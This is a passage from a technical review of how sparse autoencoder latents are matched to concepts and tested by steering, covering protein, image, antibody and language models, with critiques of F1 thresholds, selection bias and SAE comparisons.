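They took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and converted the database's annotations into a yes/no label for every amino acid. They split the proteins evenly into a validation set and a held-out test set. They tested 433 concepts, keeping only those that covered more than 10 separate domains (annotated stretches of a protein) or more than 1,500 amino acids in the validation set. They divided each latent's activations by its maximum, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept the best threshold for each pair of latent and concept.

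A latent counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on both the validation set and the held-out set. The earlier comparison of up to 2,548 latents per layer with at most 46 neurons used this test.

As shares of the units in a layer, those counts are much closer. In the best layer for each, about 25% of the 10,240 latents matched a concept, compared with about 14% of the 320 neurons, so the share for latents is less than twice the share for neurons. The number of concepts matched is stronger evidence for latents, at 143 compared with 15 for neurons, but 290 of the 433 concepts still had no matching latent.

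Simon and Zou may also have scored neurons slightly unfairly. They scaled each neuron's activation from its minimum to its maximum and counted the neuron as on when the scaled value was above a threshold. A neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, so this method would miss a neuron whose lowest values mark a concept.

In Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. This makes sense because a shuffled network still receives a different input vector for each amino acid, and the SAE can recover that difference. A high F1 for a concept directly visible in the input is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything. Simon and Zou tried 20 SAEs per layer for the real model and only six for the shuffled one, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between thousands of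 Swiss-Prot matches and none.

### Recall by domain

Simon and Zou changed the usual definition of recall because many latents activate on far fewer amino acids than the annotations cover. For example, latent f/7653 activates on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It activates in all 45 of these domains in the test set and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. Under the usual definition, its recall is only 0.011 because it misses nearly all of the amino acids in each domain, and its F1 is 0.02.

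Recall is therefore counted by domain, with a domain treated as found if the latent is on for at least one of its amino acids. This raises both the recall and the F1 of f/7653 to 1.0. Precision is still calculated over individual amino acids.

This seems reasonable for a latent like f/7653, which identifies the domain without marking its full extent, but it makes high recall very easy to get. A latent that is on at random for 2% of amino acids would hit at least one position in about 97% of domains that are 180 amino acids long. Its precision would only equal the share of amino acids that belong to the concept, so it couldn't beat the prevalence baseline. But when recall is close to 1, a latent needs a precision of just over one-third to pass the 0.5 cut-off.

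Counting by domain also helps explain why so many latents passed, because several latents that each activate on a different part of the same domain can all get full recall. Even if the layer with 2,548 matching latents covered all 143 concepts, it would average about 18 latents per concept. The number of matching latents is therefore a poor measure of how much of biology the SAE covers, and the number of matched concepts is a better one.

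An F1 score can also distinguish a specific latent from a more general one. Simon and Zou describe three latents with similar decoder directions that all match the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors. These receptors bring nutrients into bacteria, and a beta barrel is a cylinder of protein strands. One latent, f/1503, activates almost only on these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two also activate on beta barrels in other proteins and have scores of 0.793 and 0.611. If their recall is close to 1, their precision is about 0.66 and 0.44.

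You can't tell from F1 alone that these latents are too general, because a latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.44 would also have an F1 of 0.611 but would be too narrow. The two lower-scoring latents may be more useful to someone looking for beta barrels in general.

Some false positives are caused by mistakes in the labels. Latent f/939 activates on one position in the Nudix box, a short sequence motif. Simon and Zou found a protein with a strong activation but no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and the protein does have the motif according to InterPro, another database. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview asked whether a standard search for similar sequences would also have found the missing label. Missing labels lower the measured precision of a good latent, so it helps to check some false positives before rejecting one.

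### The best of 2,500 scores

Testing 500 latents at five thresholds gives 2,500 scores for each concept. The highest of these is likely to be too high, because the search favours latents that scored well by chance on that set of examples.

Suppose 50 latents all have a true F1 of 0.60, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 50 measured scores will be about 0.67 on average. On new data, the latent with that score will score about 0.60, because it is no better than the other 49.

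Completely false discoveries are mainly a problem in small samples. If 20 of 100 examples have the concept and an unrelated latent is on for 20 examples chosen at random, the latent has to be on for at least 11 of the 20 examples with the concept to beat the baseline by 0.2. This happens with probability of about 1 in 12,500. With 2,500 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. With 1,000 examples in the same proportions, the chance is practically zero.

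Real searches fall between these cases. The five scores for one latent are closely related, so there are fewer than 2,500 independent tries. But near-copies of the same protein don't count as independent examples, so a large dataset may contain much less evidence than you would expect from its size. Rare concepts also have few positive examples, even in a large dataset.

To avoid picking a latent that scores well by luck, researchers usually choose the latent and its threshold on one set of examples, then compute its F1 once on another. Simon and Zou did this, requiring an F1 above 0.5 on the held-out set as well. This check was important because they tested about 22 million combinations of latent, concept and threshold per layer. However, they don't describe keeping similar proteins on the same side of the split, so a latent that detects a protein family rather than the concept could still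 score well on the held-out set.

Haque and colleagues, who did keep similar sequences together, used the validation set to decide which latents were features. But they describe fitting the probe on "training-validation data", so the same labels may have influenced both the probe and the choice of latents. The test set would give a fairer score for the selected latents.

A permutation test can estimate how high the best F1 would be by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the search and records the highest F1. After several hundred shuffles, they check whether the highest F1 from the real labels exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. The test accounts for overlapping latents and the choice of threshold if the researcher repeats every step that used the labels, including training the probe. If the data contain groups of similar proteins, the shuffling must also preserve those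 groups.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A researcher who wants a list of latents, not just the best one, may care more about how many on the list are false discoveries. The false discovery rate is the share of selected latents that are false discoveries, averaged over many repetitions of the study. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate with a statistical method called model-X knockoffs.

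A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but it is generated without looking at the labels. Enkhbayar fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all the latents and their knockoffs together, and computes for each latent

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents have W above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

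(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate. For example, if 100 latents have W ≥ t and nine have W ≤ −t, the ratio is 10/100, which just meets a target of 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The SAE had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their correlations from 4,096 sentences, so he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This step doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't cause selection bias, but it can discard rare latents that are informative. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of the inputs, which suggests that discarding rare latents could matter. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents.

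The guarantee requires the knockoffs to match the distribution of the real latents. Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. So the 10% is better seen as a target than as a proven limit. Even with perfect knockoffs, it would limit only the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies, and the share among these 129 latents could be higher.

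Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. An L1 penalty can put all the weight on one of several similar latents, which makes the rest look useless. He takes strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading latents, but under the method's assumptions, useless latents will often have negative values by chance. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is on the training data, so it gives little independent support.

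The main difficulty for a targeted search is that knockoffs, unlike F1, test whether a latent helps predict the label when all the other latents are already available. In the French example, latent C has no association with French on its own, but it helps once A is available, so a knockoff test with enough data should select it. An exact copy of a good latent adds nothing, so it would count as a false discovery. Knockoffs can therefore make the probe stage more reliable, but they don't replace testing latents one at a time.

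### One latent or several

One-to-one matching chooses the single latent with the highest F1. It works badly when feature splitting divides a concept among several narrower latents, because each has low recall. Many-to-one matching can assign a concept a small group of latents, which counts as active when any of its members is active.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINOv2. It uses bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. A latent counts as on when its activation is above zero.

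Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds the group one latent at a time:

1. Find the latent that best matches the positive examples not yet covered.
2. Add it to the group and mark the examples it covers as done.
3. Repeat until the group reaches its maximum size or a new latent no longer raises the group's F1, in which case leave that latent out.

In the first step, if a latent is on for an example that is already covered, that counts as a false positive. This makes the method less likely to pick several copies of the same latent. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores doesn't penalize such copies.

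Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each latent by F0.5 instead of F1. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 texts are French. A broad latent is on for 160 of them and for 140 other texts, which gives an F1 of 0.64 and an F0.5 of 0.57. A latent for French news is on for 90 French texts and 10 others, which gives an F1 of 0.60 and an F0.5 of 0.75. Selecting by F1 adds the broad latent first. Its 140 false positives then stay in the group, because adding more latents can't turn the group off for any text. Even if later latents covered the other 40 French texts with no new false positives, the group's F1 would reach only 0.74. Selecting by F0.5 adds the news latent first. Adding a latent for French poetry that covers another 80 French texts, with 10 new false positives, then raises the group's F1 to 0.87.

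In the experiments, groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents for all four types of SAE, and F0.5 usually gave the best results. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 on the bird photographs, half the attributes needed no more than five latents. But the groups did much worse than linear probes on the image models' own activations, so simple on/off combinations of a few latents don't capture much of the information about these concepts.

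Klotz and colleagues also found direct evidence of selection bias when they computed the same scores for SAEs with random, untrained weights. The scores rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096, because more latents gave more chances of a good match. To correct for this, they subtract the untrained SAE's score before comparing SAEs of different sizes. A fixed cut-off such as F1 above 0.5 has no such correction, so it tends to favour larger SAEs.

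One strength of F1 is that, with both kinds of matching, it was clearly lower for untrained SAEs and random activations than for trained SAEs. Three other popular measures of SAE quality failed this check on at least one of the two datasets, and one of them was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Klotz and colleagues then tested whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted, or whether a street scene includes an umbrella. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs for birds and 2,534 for everyday scenes. Latents that detect the concept should turn on when it is added and off when it is removed.

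For birds, SAEs with higher matching scores tended to respond better to these changes. For everyday scenes, the relationship was close to zero with groups of latents and negative with single latents chosen by F1. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for bird photographs, F1 scores improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to the edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply.

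These correlations suggest that a latent can get a better F1 by matching a better correlate of the concept, rather than the concept itself. In one TopK SAE, the latent with the best F1 for "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its strongest examples, and one of them contained no visible ball. The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a high-scoring latent is worse than a low-scoring one in the same SAE.

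## A full search in antibody language models

Haque and colleagues labelled antibodies, trained a probe, tested single latents and then tried to steer the model with the best ones. Their main concept was an antibody's J gene. This was a convenient choice because every generated antibody also has a J gene, so they could count how often steering changed it.

### Antibodies, J genes and p-IgGen

An antibody has heavy and light protein chains. The part of each chain that binds to a target has three loops that vary greatly between antibodies. These six loops are the complementarity-determining regions (CDRs), and CDRH3 is the third loop of the heavy chain.

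A cell builds the gene for the variable part of the heavy chain by joining one V, one D and one J segment, each picked from several versions. Humans have six working J genes for the heavy chain, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6. The J gene supplies the last 15 to 20 amino acids of the variable part, including the end of CDRH3. Mutations can later change some of these amino acids.

Because the loops vary in length, the hundredth amino acid of one antibody may correspond to the ninety-fifth of another. The IMGT numbering scheme gives equivalent positions the same number in every antibody.

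The model is p-IgGen, which generates the heavy chain and then the light chain, one amino acid at a time. *p-IgGen* (2024) describes it as similar to GPT-2 but much smaller, with three attention layers, 17 million parameters and activation vectors of 768 numbers. Turnbull, Oglic and colleagues trained it on about 250 million single chains and then on 1.8 million pairs of heavy and light chains. Haque and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs, with 24,576 latents each, on p-IgGen's activations for the same 1.8 million pairs.

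### The labelled antibodies and the probe

For the search, the team used 149,069 labelled antibody pairs from three public databases. They had compiled this set for a different project on binding to the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2.

After dividing the antibodies by cluster, they followed the two stages described earlier, shortlisting 500 latents and trying five thresholds for each. Most of the results come from layer 3, the last layer, which they chose because they expected it to hold the most complete representation of the sequence.

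The first probe predicted which CDR, if any, each amino acid belongs to. It was right 99% of the time using the latents and 98% using p-IgGen's neurons. The one-point difference doesn't mean much, since the probe on latents had 32 times as many inputs. Most amino acids also lie outside the CDRs, so even a probe that always predicted "outside" would have a fairly high accuracy. But the result suggests that the SAE kept the information about where the CDRs are.

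For J genes, the probe on latents had a macro F1 of 0.93. This is the plain average of the F1 scores for the six genes, so a rare gene counts as much as a common one. The lowest score was 0.80 for IGHJ1, mostly because the probe missed 29% of the antibodies that use it. If the probe's training data included the validation set, as the paper's wording suggests, these scores are somewhat too high.

High scores are less impressive for J genes than they would be for a property such as binding strength, because the sequence contains the J gene's amino acids almost unchanged. Haque and colleagues note that tyrosine at IMGT position 117 is unique to IGHJ4, so a one-line program that checks this position would probably detect IGHJ4 quite well. The search is useful for finding out how p-IgGen represents the gene, but it isn't needed just to identify the gene.

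### One latent at a time

The single-latent scores vary much more than the probe's. Haque and colleagues report the highest F1 for each gene and the score a latent needs to count as a feature, which is 0.2 above the prevalence baseline. Subtracting 0.2 gives the baseline B, and solving the baseline formula for the share π gives

π = B / (2 − B)

For IGHJ4, B is 0.513, so π = 0.513/1.487, or 34.5%. The six shares calculated this way add up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that the calculation is right.

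| Gene | Share of antibodies | Baseline | Needed to pass | Best single latent | Features | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGHJ1 | 2.2% | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 1 | 0.80 |
| IGHJ2 | 10.7% | 0.193 | 0.393 | 0.758 | 6 | 0.94 |
| IGHJ3 | 8.9% | 0.164 | 0.364 | 0.866 | 17 | 0.96 |
| IGHJ4 | 34.5% | 0.513 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 1 | 0.98 |
| IGHJ5 | 24.8% | 0.398 | 0.598 | 0.486 | 0 | 0.95 |
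| IGHJ6 | 18.8% | 0.317 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 16 | 0.98 |

The best IGHJ1 latent passes with an F1 of 0.366, while the best IGHJ5 latent fails with a higher F1 of 0.486. This seems right because the IGHJ1 latent covers 34% of the distance between its baseline and a perfect score, while the IGHJ5 latent covers only 15%.

Still, the IGHJ1 "feature" is a poor detector. Its F1 of 0.366 could mean that 37% of the antibodies it picks out use IGHJ1 and that it finds 37% of all the antibodies that use it. With perfect recall, its precision would be only 22%.

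IGHJ5 is the clearest case of a concept that the latents represent only jointly. The probe identifies it with an F1 of 0.95, but no single latent in layer 3 does much better than labeling every example positive. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the team reported features for IGHJ5 in earlier layers, so the problem may be specific to the last layer.

That first version also shows how much depends on the definition of a feature. It counted any latent with an F1 above 0.5, which gave 85 features for IGHJ4 in layer 3, far more than for any other gene. The team described this as a strong preference for IGHJ4. But the baseline for IGHJ4 is 0.513, so a latent that is on for every antibody would have passed. Under the revised rule, 85 features became one:

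| Layer | IGHJ4 features, F1 above 0.5 | IGHJ4 features, 0.2 above baseline | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197 | 1 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 266 | 4 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 189 | 4 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 85 | 1 | 0.752 |

The best IGHJ2 score also changed between versions, from 0.521 to 0.758, while the other five stayed the same. One of the two figures may be a mistake.

There are also four layer numbers, although Turnbull and colleagues describe only three attention layers. Layer 0 may be the input embeddings, which common software for these models returns along with the output of each layer. If so, a latent scored 0.930 before any attention layer had processed the sequence, and it would be hard to attribute that score to anything p-IgGen had learned about antibodies.

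### Does the choice of antibodies matter?

Haque and colleagues say a random sample of the same size from the Observed Antibody Space, the largest of their sources, should give qualitatively the same results. That may be true of the latents, but the feature counts depend on how common each gene is.

*The Usage of Human IGHJ Genes Follows a Particular Non-random Selection* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reports that IGHJ4 accounts for more than 40% of human heavy chains, IGHJ3, IGHJ5 and IGHJ6 for 10 to 20% each, and IGHJ1 and IGHJ2 for less than 4% each. The pattern was much the same in healthy people and in patients with various diseases. Compared with these proportions, the labelled antibodies contain less IGHJ4 and more IGHJ5 and IGHJ2.

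Suppose 45% of the antibodies in a more typical sample used IGHJ4. The baseline would rise to 0.62, and a latent would need 0.82 to pass. The best layer 3 latent would also score higher, because more of the antibodies it picks out would use IGHJ4. But with the same recall and false positive rate as before, it would pass only if that recall were close to 1. So the single IGHJ4 feature in layer 3 might not count as a feature in a different sample, even with the same model and SAE.

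### Were the scores inflated by selection?

The scores in the table come from the validation set that the team also used to choose the latents and thresholds, which tends to inflate them. The effect is probably small. If the validation set contained a tenth of the antibodies, or about 15,000, the standard error of the best F1 would be roughly 0.006 for IGHJ4 and 0.026 for IGHJ1. The best of 2,500 equally good and independent candidates would exceed its true score by about 3.5 standard errors on average, which is 0.02 for IGHJ4 and 0.09 for IGHJ1. These latents passed by larger margins, 0.04 and 0.12. The estimated inflation may be too high because the candidates are neither equally good nor independent, or too low because similar antibodies don't count as separate examples.

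### Three latents for IGHJ4

The team looked closely at the three latents in layer 3 with the highest F1 for IGHJ4 (463, 4720 and 6276). Only one passes the feature rule, but all three beat the baseline.

The latents' activations are spread over a range of positions near the end of the heavy chain when positions are counted from the start of the sequence. After alignment with IMGT numbering, each latent activates mostly at a single position. So the latents follow the antibody's structure rather than a fixed distance from the start.

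Latent 463 activates on the glutamine at position 120, and latent 4720 activates on the glycine at position 119. Haque and colleagues describe both amino acids as conserved across all human J genes. Latent 6276 activates on the tyrosine at position 117 that is unique to IGHJ4.

The two best latents for IGHJ4 activate on amino acids that other J genes share. According to the team, they respond to these amino acids when a sequence typical of IGHJ4 comes before them. This is possible because p-IgGen reads from left to right, so its activation vector at position 119 can contain information about everything before it. The position where a latent activates can therefore be a poor guide to what it detects, and someone who looked only at the highlighted amino acids might think these latents were markers for J genes in general.

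Latent 6276 seems the most natural IGHJ4 detector of the three, yet it has the lowest F1. If it activated strongly on that tyrosine in every IGHJ4 antibody and nowhere else, its score would be close to 1. It may fail to activate in some antibodies because TopK keeps only 32 latents per position. The averaging and min-max scaling could also lower its score by leaving a weak but reliable activation below all five thresholds.

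### Steering with the three latents

Next, the team steered p-IgGen with each latent at several strengths and generated 1,000 antibodies at each strength. If a latent controlled the choice of gene, the share of antibodies with IGHJ4 should have risen with the strength. None of the three latents had a predictable effect.

Haque and colleagues suggest that the cause is feature splitting, where the SAE has broken up the J gene into latents for single amino acids in particular contexts. Each latent can predict the gene, but p-IgGen would produce the gene only when several of them are active together. Haque and colleagues could have tested this by steering with all three latents at once, or with a larger group, but they report no such experiment.

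The layer may offer a simpler explanation. After the last layer, the model only converts the activation vector into a score for each possible next amino acid. When the latent for position 119 activates, the model is about to predict the amino acid at position 120, the conserved glutamine, so the latent's direction may mostly favour glutamine. Steering with it would then make glutamine more likely at every position, which wouldn't favour IGHJ4 over the other genes.

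Steering in the last layer also can't affect later positions except by changing which amino acid the model picks. Attention in p-IgGen uses the vectors that enter each layer, and the last layer's output is used only to compute the final scores. By the time the model reaches positions 117 to 120, it has already generated most of what distinguishes IGHJ4 from the other genes.

An earlier layer would therefore have been a better test of whether good predictors can steer. Layer 1 has four IGHJ4 features and a best F1 of 0.949, while layer 3 has the lowest best score of the four layers. The team says it also tried steering in all the layers, using a number of latents for various genes, and could not steer predictably. This would be the strongest evidence in the paper against steering with TopK latents, but the team reports it only as "data not shown". The team's code and datasets are on Zenodo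 as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antbody Language Models Using SAEs* (2026), but access to the files is restricted.

### How Ordered SAEs work

The team had more success with an Ordered SAE, which is trained to put the latents that matter most for reconstruction first. In a TopK SAE, the order of the latents is arbitrary.

The idea goes back to *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014). At each training step, their method draws a cut-off b from a geometric distribution and trains the network with only units 1 to b, so unit j remains with probability ρ^(j−1) for some ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.99, unit 50 is used in 61% of training steps and unit 1,000 in about one in 23,000.

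Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply this to SAEs. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the antibody study. Let x̂_m be the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents:

x̂_m = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

The loss is then a weighted sum of the errors for every possible m:

loss = Σ p(m) ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Haque and colleagues use a version in which the weights p(m) get smaller as m grows. The SAE still applies TopK, so only 32 latents are active at any position.

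The order of the latents matters for this loss. For example, suppose the activations contain two perpendicular directions of length 1, one present in half of the inputs and the other in a tenth, and the SAE has two latents. With both latents, the error is zero in either order. With only the first latent, the average squared error is 0.1 if it has learned the common direction and 0.5 if it has learned the rare one. Training an ordinary SAE favors neither order, while training an Ordered SAE puts the common direction first.

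Haque and colleagues describe the early latents as more abstract or higher-level, but a low index is only an indirect sign of this. In this example, the order depends only on how often each direction occurs, and Wang and colleagues' main theorem also orders the latents by frequency. General properties tend to be more common than specific ones (for example, "J region of an antibody" must be at least as common as "J region from IGHJ4"), but a common property need not be abstract.

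Wang and colleagues developed the method mainly so that two training runs would produce the same latents. They trained Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents on the language model Gemma-2 2B, using different random seeds, and matched the latents by decoder direction. The rank correlation between the positions of matching latents was almost 0.8. The decoder directions of the earlier latents also agreed better than in Matryoshka SAEs, which use only a few nested groups, but those of the later latents agreed less well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late latents hardly change during training. None of these experiments involved steering.

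### Latents 12 and 49

Haque and colleagues trained an Ordered SAE with 6,144 latents on layer 3 of p-IgGen. They again used a probe and F1 scores to look for latents that match IGHJ4, this time concentrating on the first 50. Latent 12 had a positive association with IGHJ4 in the F1 analysis, and latent 49 had a strongly negative probe weight.

Both latents could steer the model. As the team increased the strength of latent 12, the share of IGHJ4 antibodies rose (correlation 0.943). As they increased the strength of latent 49, the share fell (correlation −0.980).

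These correlations measure how steadily the share changed, not how much. The reported p-values imply the team used 12 steering strengths. With 1,000 antibodies at each strength, chance alone moves a share of about one-third by 1.5 percentage points. A straight-line rise of only 13 or 14 points across the 12 strengths would therefore give a correlation of about 0.94. A much larger rise that levelled off could give the same correlation.

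Latent 49 is weaker evidence than latent 12 because there are more ways to reduce a gene's share than to increase it. Anything that disrupts the end of the heavy chain could make the common gene rarer.

It's also unclear how latent 12 works. Unlike the TopK latents, both Ordered latents activate at scattered positions along the antibody. The team suggests that they signal early on which J region is coming. That could work in an early or middle layer, but in the last layer, a latent that is active at the start of the sequence can't directly affect the model's predictions 100 amino acids later. More likely, its direction changes the probabilities of certain amino acids throughout the sequence, and these changes happen to favour IGHJ4 in the J region. Checking which amino acids the direction favours would help to test this.

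If steering changed amino acids everywhere, it could produce worse antibodies. The team therefore examined 1,000 antibodies that it generated with latent 12 at a strength of 6.5:

| Measure | Steered | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences from test antibodies, heavy chain | 23.83 | 22.91 |
| Average differences from test antibodies, light chain | 20.34 | 19.81 |
| Diversity | 0.21 | 0.20 |
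| Likelihood according to ESM-2 | −0.325 | −0.330 |

All the differences are statistically significant but small, and a standard numbering program recognised a heavy and a light chain in every sequence. So steering at this strength doesn't seem to damage the antibodies much.

The table can't isolate the effect of steering, because it compares steered antibodies with natural ones, not with unsteered ones from p-IgGen. For example, the steered antibodies' light chains are slightly further from the test antibodies than natural light chains are. This could be a side effect of steering, since the light chain has no heavy J gene, or it could come from p-IgGen itself. Turnbull and colleagues had already found that the model's light chains are slightly more novel than natural ones without steering.

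### The search in two other models

The team repeated parts of the study on IgLM, which has 13 million parameters, and ProGen2-OAS, which has 764 million. These are the best F1 scores for TopK latents in the last layer of each model, with the p-IgGen results for comparison:

| Gene | p-IgGen | IgLM | ProGen2-OAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGHJ1 | 0.366 | no strong latent | 0.535 |
| IGHJ3 | 0.866 | 0.641 | 0.775 |
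| IGHJ4 | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.679 |
| IGHJ6 | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.692 |

The team found no strong latents for IGHJ2 or IGHJ5 in either of the new models. IGHJ5 is therefore difficult in all three models, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one SAE.

If the team used the same labelled antibodies, a latent needs a score of 0.713 to count as an IGHJ4 feature, and no latent in either model scores that high. The top latents in both models activate in or near the J region, but they are less closely tied to particular IMGT positions than the top latents in p-IgGen.

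For steering, the team chose one low-index latent associated with IGHJ6 in each model's Ordered SAE. The correlation was 0.986 in ProGen2-OAS and 0.872 in IgLM. These results are useful evidence that the success with latent 12 wasn't due to chance, since they cover another gene and a model 45 times as large. But the team reports no attempt to steer these models with TopK latents, so the evidence that Ordered and TopK SAEs differ in steering comes only from p-IgGen.

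### Is the comparison between the SAEs fair?

In their abstract, Haque and colleagues conclude that TopK SAEs are good enough for matching latents to concepts, and that Ordered SAEs are preferable for precise steering. The results are compatible with this, but the two SAEs differed in several ways besides the ordering:

| | TopK SAE | Ordered SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 24,576 | 6,144 |
| Antibody pairs used for training | 1,800,545 | 100,000 |
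| Latents considered for steering | the 500 with the largest positive probe weights | the first 50 by index |
| Basis for the final choice | highest F1 | F1 for latent 12, probe weight for latent 49 |

The team trained a smaller Ordered SAE on less data to save time, because the method computes many nested reconstructions. But the smaller size could itself affect steering. An SAE with a quarter as many latents has less room for narrow ones, so a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents might also have contained a broad latent that could steer the choice of gene.

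The selection rules probably matter even more. The three TopK latents were those with the highest F1, and selecting by F1 favours latents that activate on a single amino acid indicative of the concept. Restricting the search to low indices favours latents that explain a lot of p-IgGen's activations, and such latents may have more influence on the output whatever the concept. A comparable rule for the TopK SAE would be to consider only frequently active latents. The team also excluded TopK latents with negative weights from its shortlist, so it would have missed a TopK equivalent of latent 49.

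There is also no F1 score for latent 12, so you can't tell whether the Ordered SAE found a latent that predicts IGHJ4 less well but steers better, or one that does both well.

A fairer test would train both kinds of SAE with the same number of latents on the same antibodies, and choose latents from each by the same rule. It would steer with all of the first 50 Ordered latents, plus some random directions of the same length, to see how unusual latent 12 is. It would also include layer 1, where single TopK latents predict IGHJ4 best and where steering can still affect what later layers compute.

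## Searches for languages and grammatical categories

Antibodies that use IGHJ4 can differ from other antibodies in many ways besides the J gene, so a latent may predict the gene by detecting something that usually accompanies it. Grammar allows a more controlled comparison, because a researcher can write two sentences that differ in only one grammatical category.

### Minimal pairs

Linguists call "The parent near the cars" and "The parents near the cars" a minimal pair because they differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The first should continue with "was" and the second with "were". In ordinary text, plural nouns might be more common in some topics than in others, and a latent for one of those topics would then help to predict plurals. Both members of a minimal pair have the same topic, so that latent would not help to distinguish them.

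The effect on F1 is easy to work out. Let r be the share of plural sentences in which a latent is on, and f the share of singular sentences in which it is on. Half of the sentences are plural, so

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

If a latent depends only on the words the two sentences share, it is active in both or in neither. Its r and f are then equal, so its F1 can't exceed the prevalence baseline of 2/3, even by chance in a small sample.

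Minimal pairs don't remove confounders that change with the category. Most English plurals end in "s", so a latent for that ending would look like a plural latent unless the pairs include nouns such as "men" and "children". Researchers also tend to build the sentences from a few templates, and a latent that does well on those sentences may do worse on ordinary text.

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models process linguistic knowledge, also scores latents on minimal pairs. Minimal pairs are useful for interventions too, because a researcher can copy a latent's activation from one sentence to the same place in the other and see whether the model continues as if the category had changed.

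### Grammatical number in English

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) searched for latents that match singular and plural subjects, mainly in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP component, and on the embeddings, the vectors the model starts from for each token.

Their first selection score was Cliff's delta, which compares a latent's activations on randomly chosen plural and singular examples:

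δ = P(plural activation is higher) − P(singular activation is higher)

They kept latents with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. Unlike F1, delta needs no threshold for counting a latent as on, and rescaling the activations doesn't change it. For a latent that is only ever on or off, delta is r − f, so an unrelated latent scores about zero.

In practice the cut-off is about as strict as the one Haque and colleagues used for antibodies. A latent that is never on for singular nouns must be on for more than 70% of plural nouns to pass. Requiring an F1 at least 0.2 above the baseline would raise that minimum to 76%.

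A second screen used gradients to estimate which latents affect the choice of verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov then swapped the activations of the remaining latents between the two sentences of each pair. They measured the effect with a score B, which is high when the model prefers singular verbs. It combines the log of P(singular form)/P(plural form) over 367 pairs of verb forms, with less weight on verbs the model was unlikely to produce. A single pair such as "is" and "are" could give a misleading score, because a latent for the present progressive ("is running") might also affect those words.

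The strength of a latent is the fraction of the difference between the two sentences that the swap removes. For a plural sentence that receives the singular activation,

strength = (B after the swap − B for the plural sentence) / (B for the singular sentence − B for the plural sentence)

A latent passed if its strength was above 0.2 in either direction. These are the results for one prominent embedding latent in each model. The first number is for making a plural sentence singular, and the second is for the reverse.

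| Model | "The man in the park" | "The man that the dog sees" | "The man that the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the last column, the next verb has to agree with "dog", so the swap applies to that noun. The value of 1.10 means that after the swap, the model preferred singular verbs slightly more than it does for an ordinary singular sentence.

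These effects are large for a single latent, and the intervention confirmed the selection. Nearly all the embedding latents that passed were more active on plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as linguists often describe English. They also note that in Pythia and Gemma, making a sentence singular was mostly easier than making it plural. Llama's main latent shows the opposite, so this argument doesn't hold for all three models.

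The SAE itself might also explain part of the pattern. An SAE can activate fewer latents by including the more common state in its bias and using a latent only for the less common one. If singular nouns are more common, this could produce latents for plural nouns but not singular ones, even when the model represents both in the same way.

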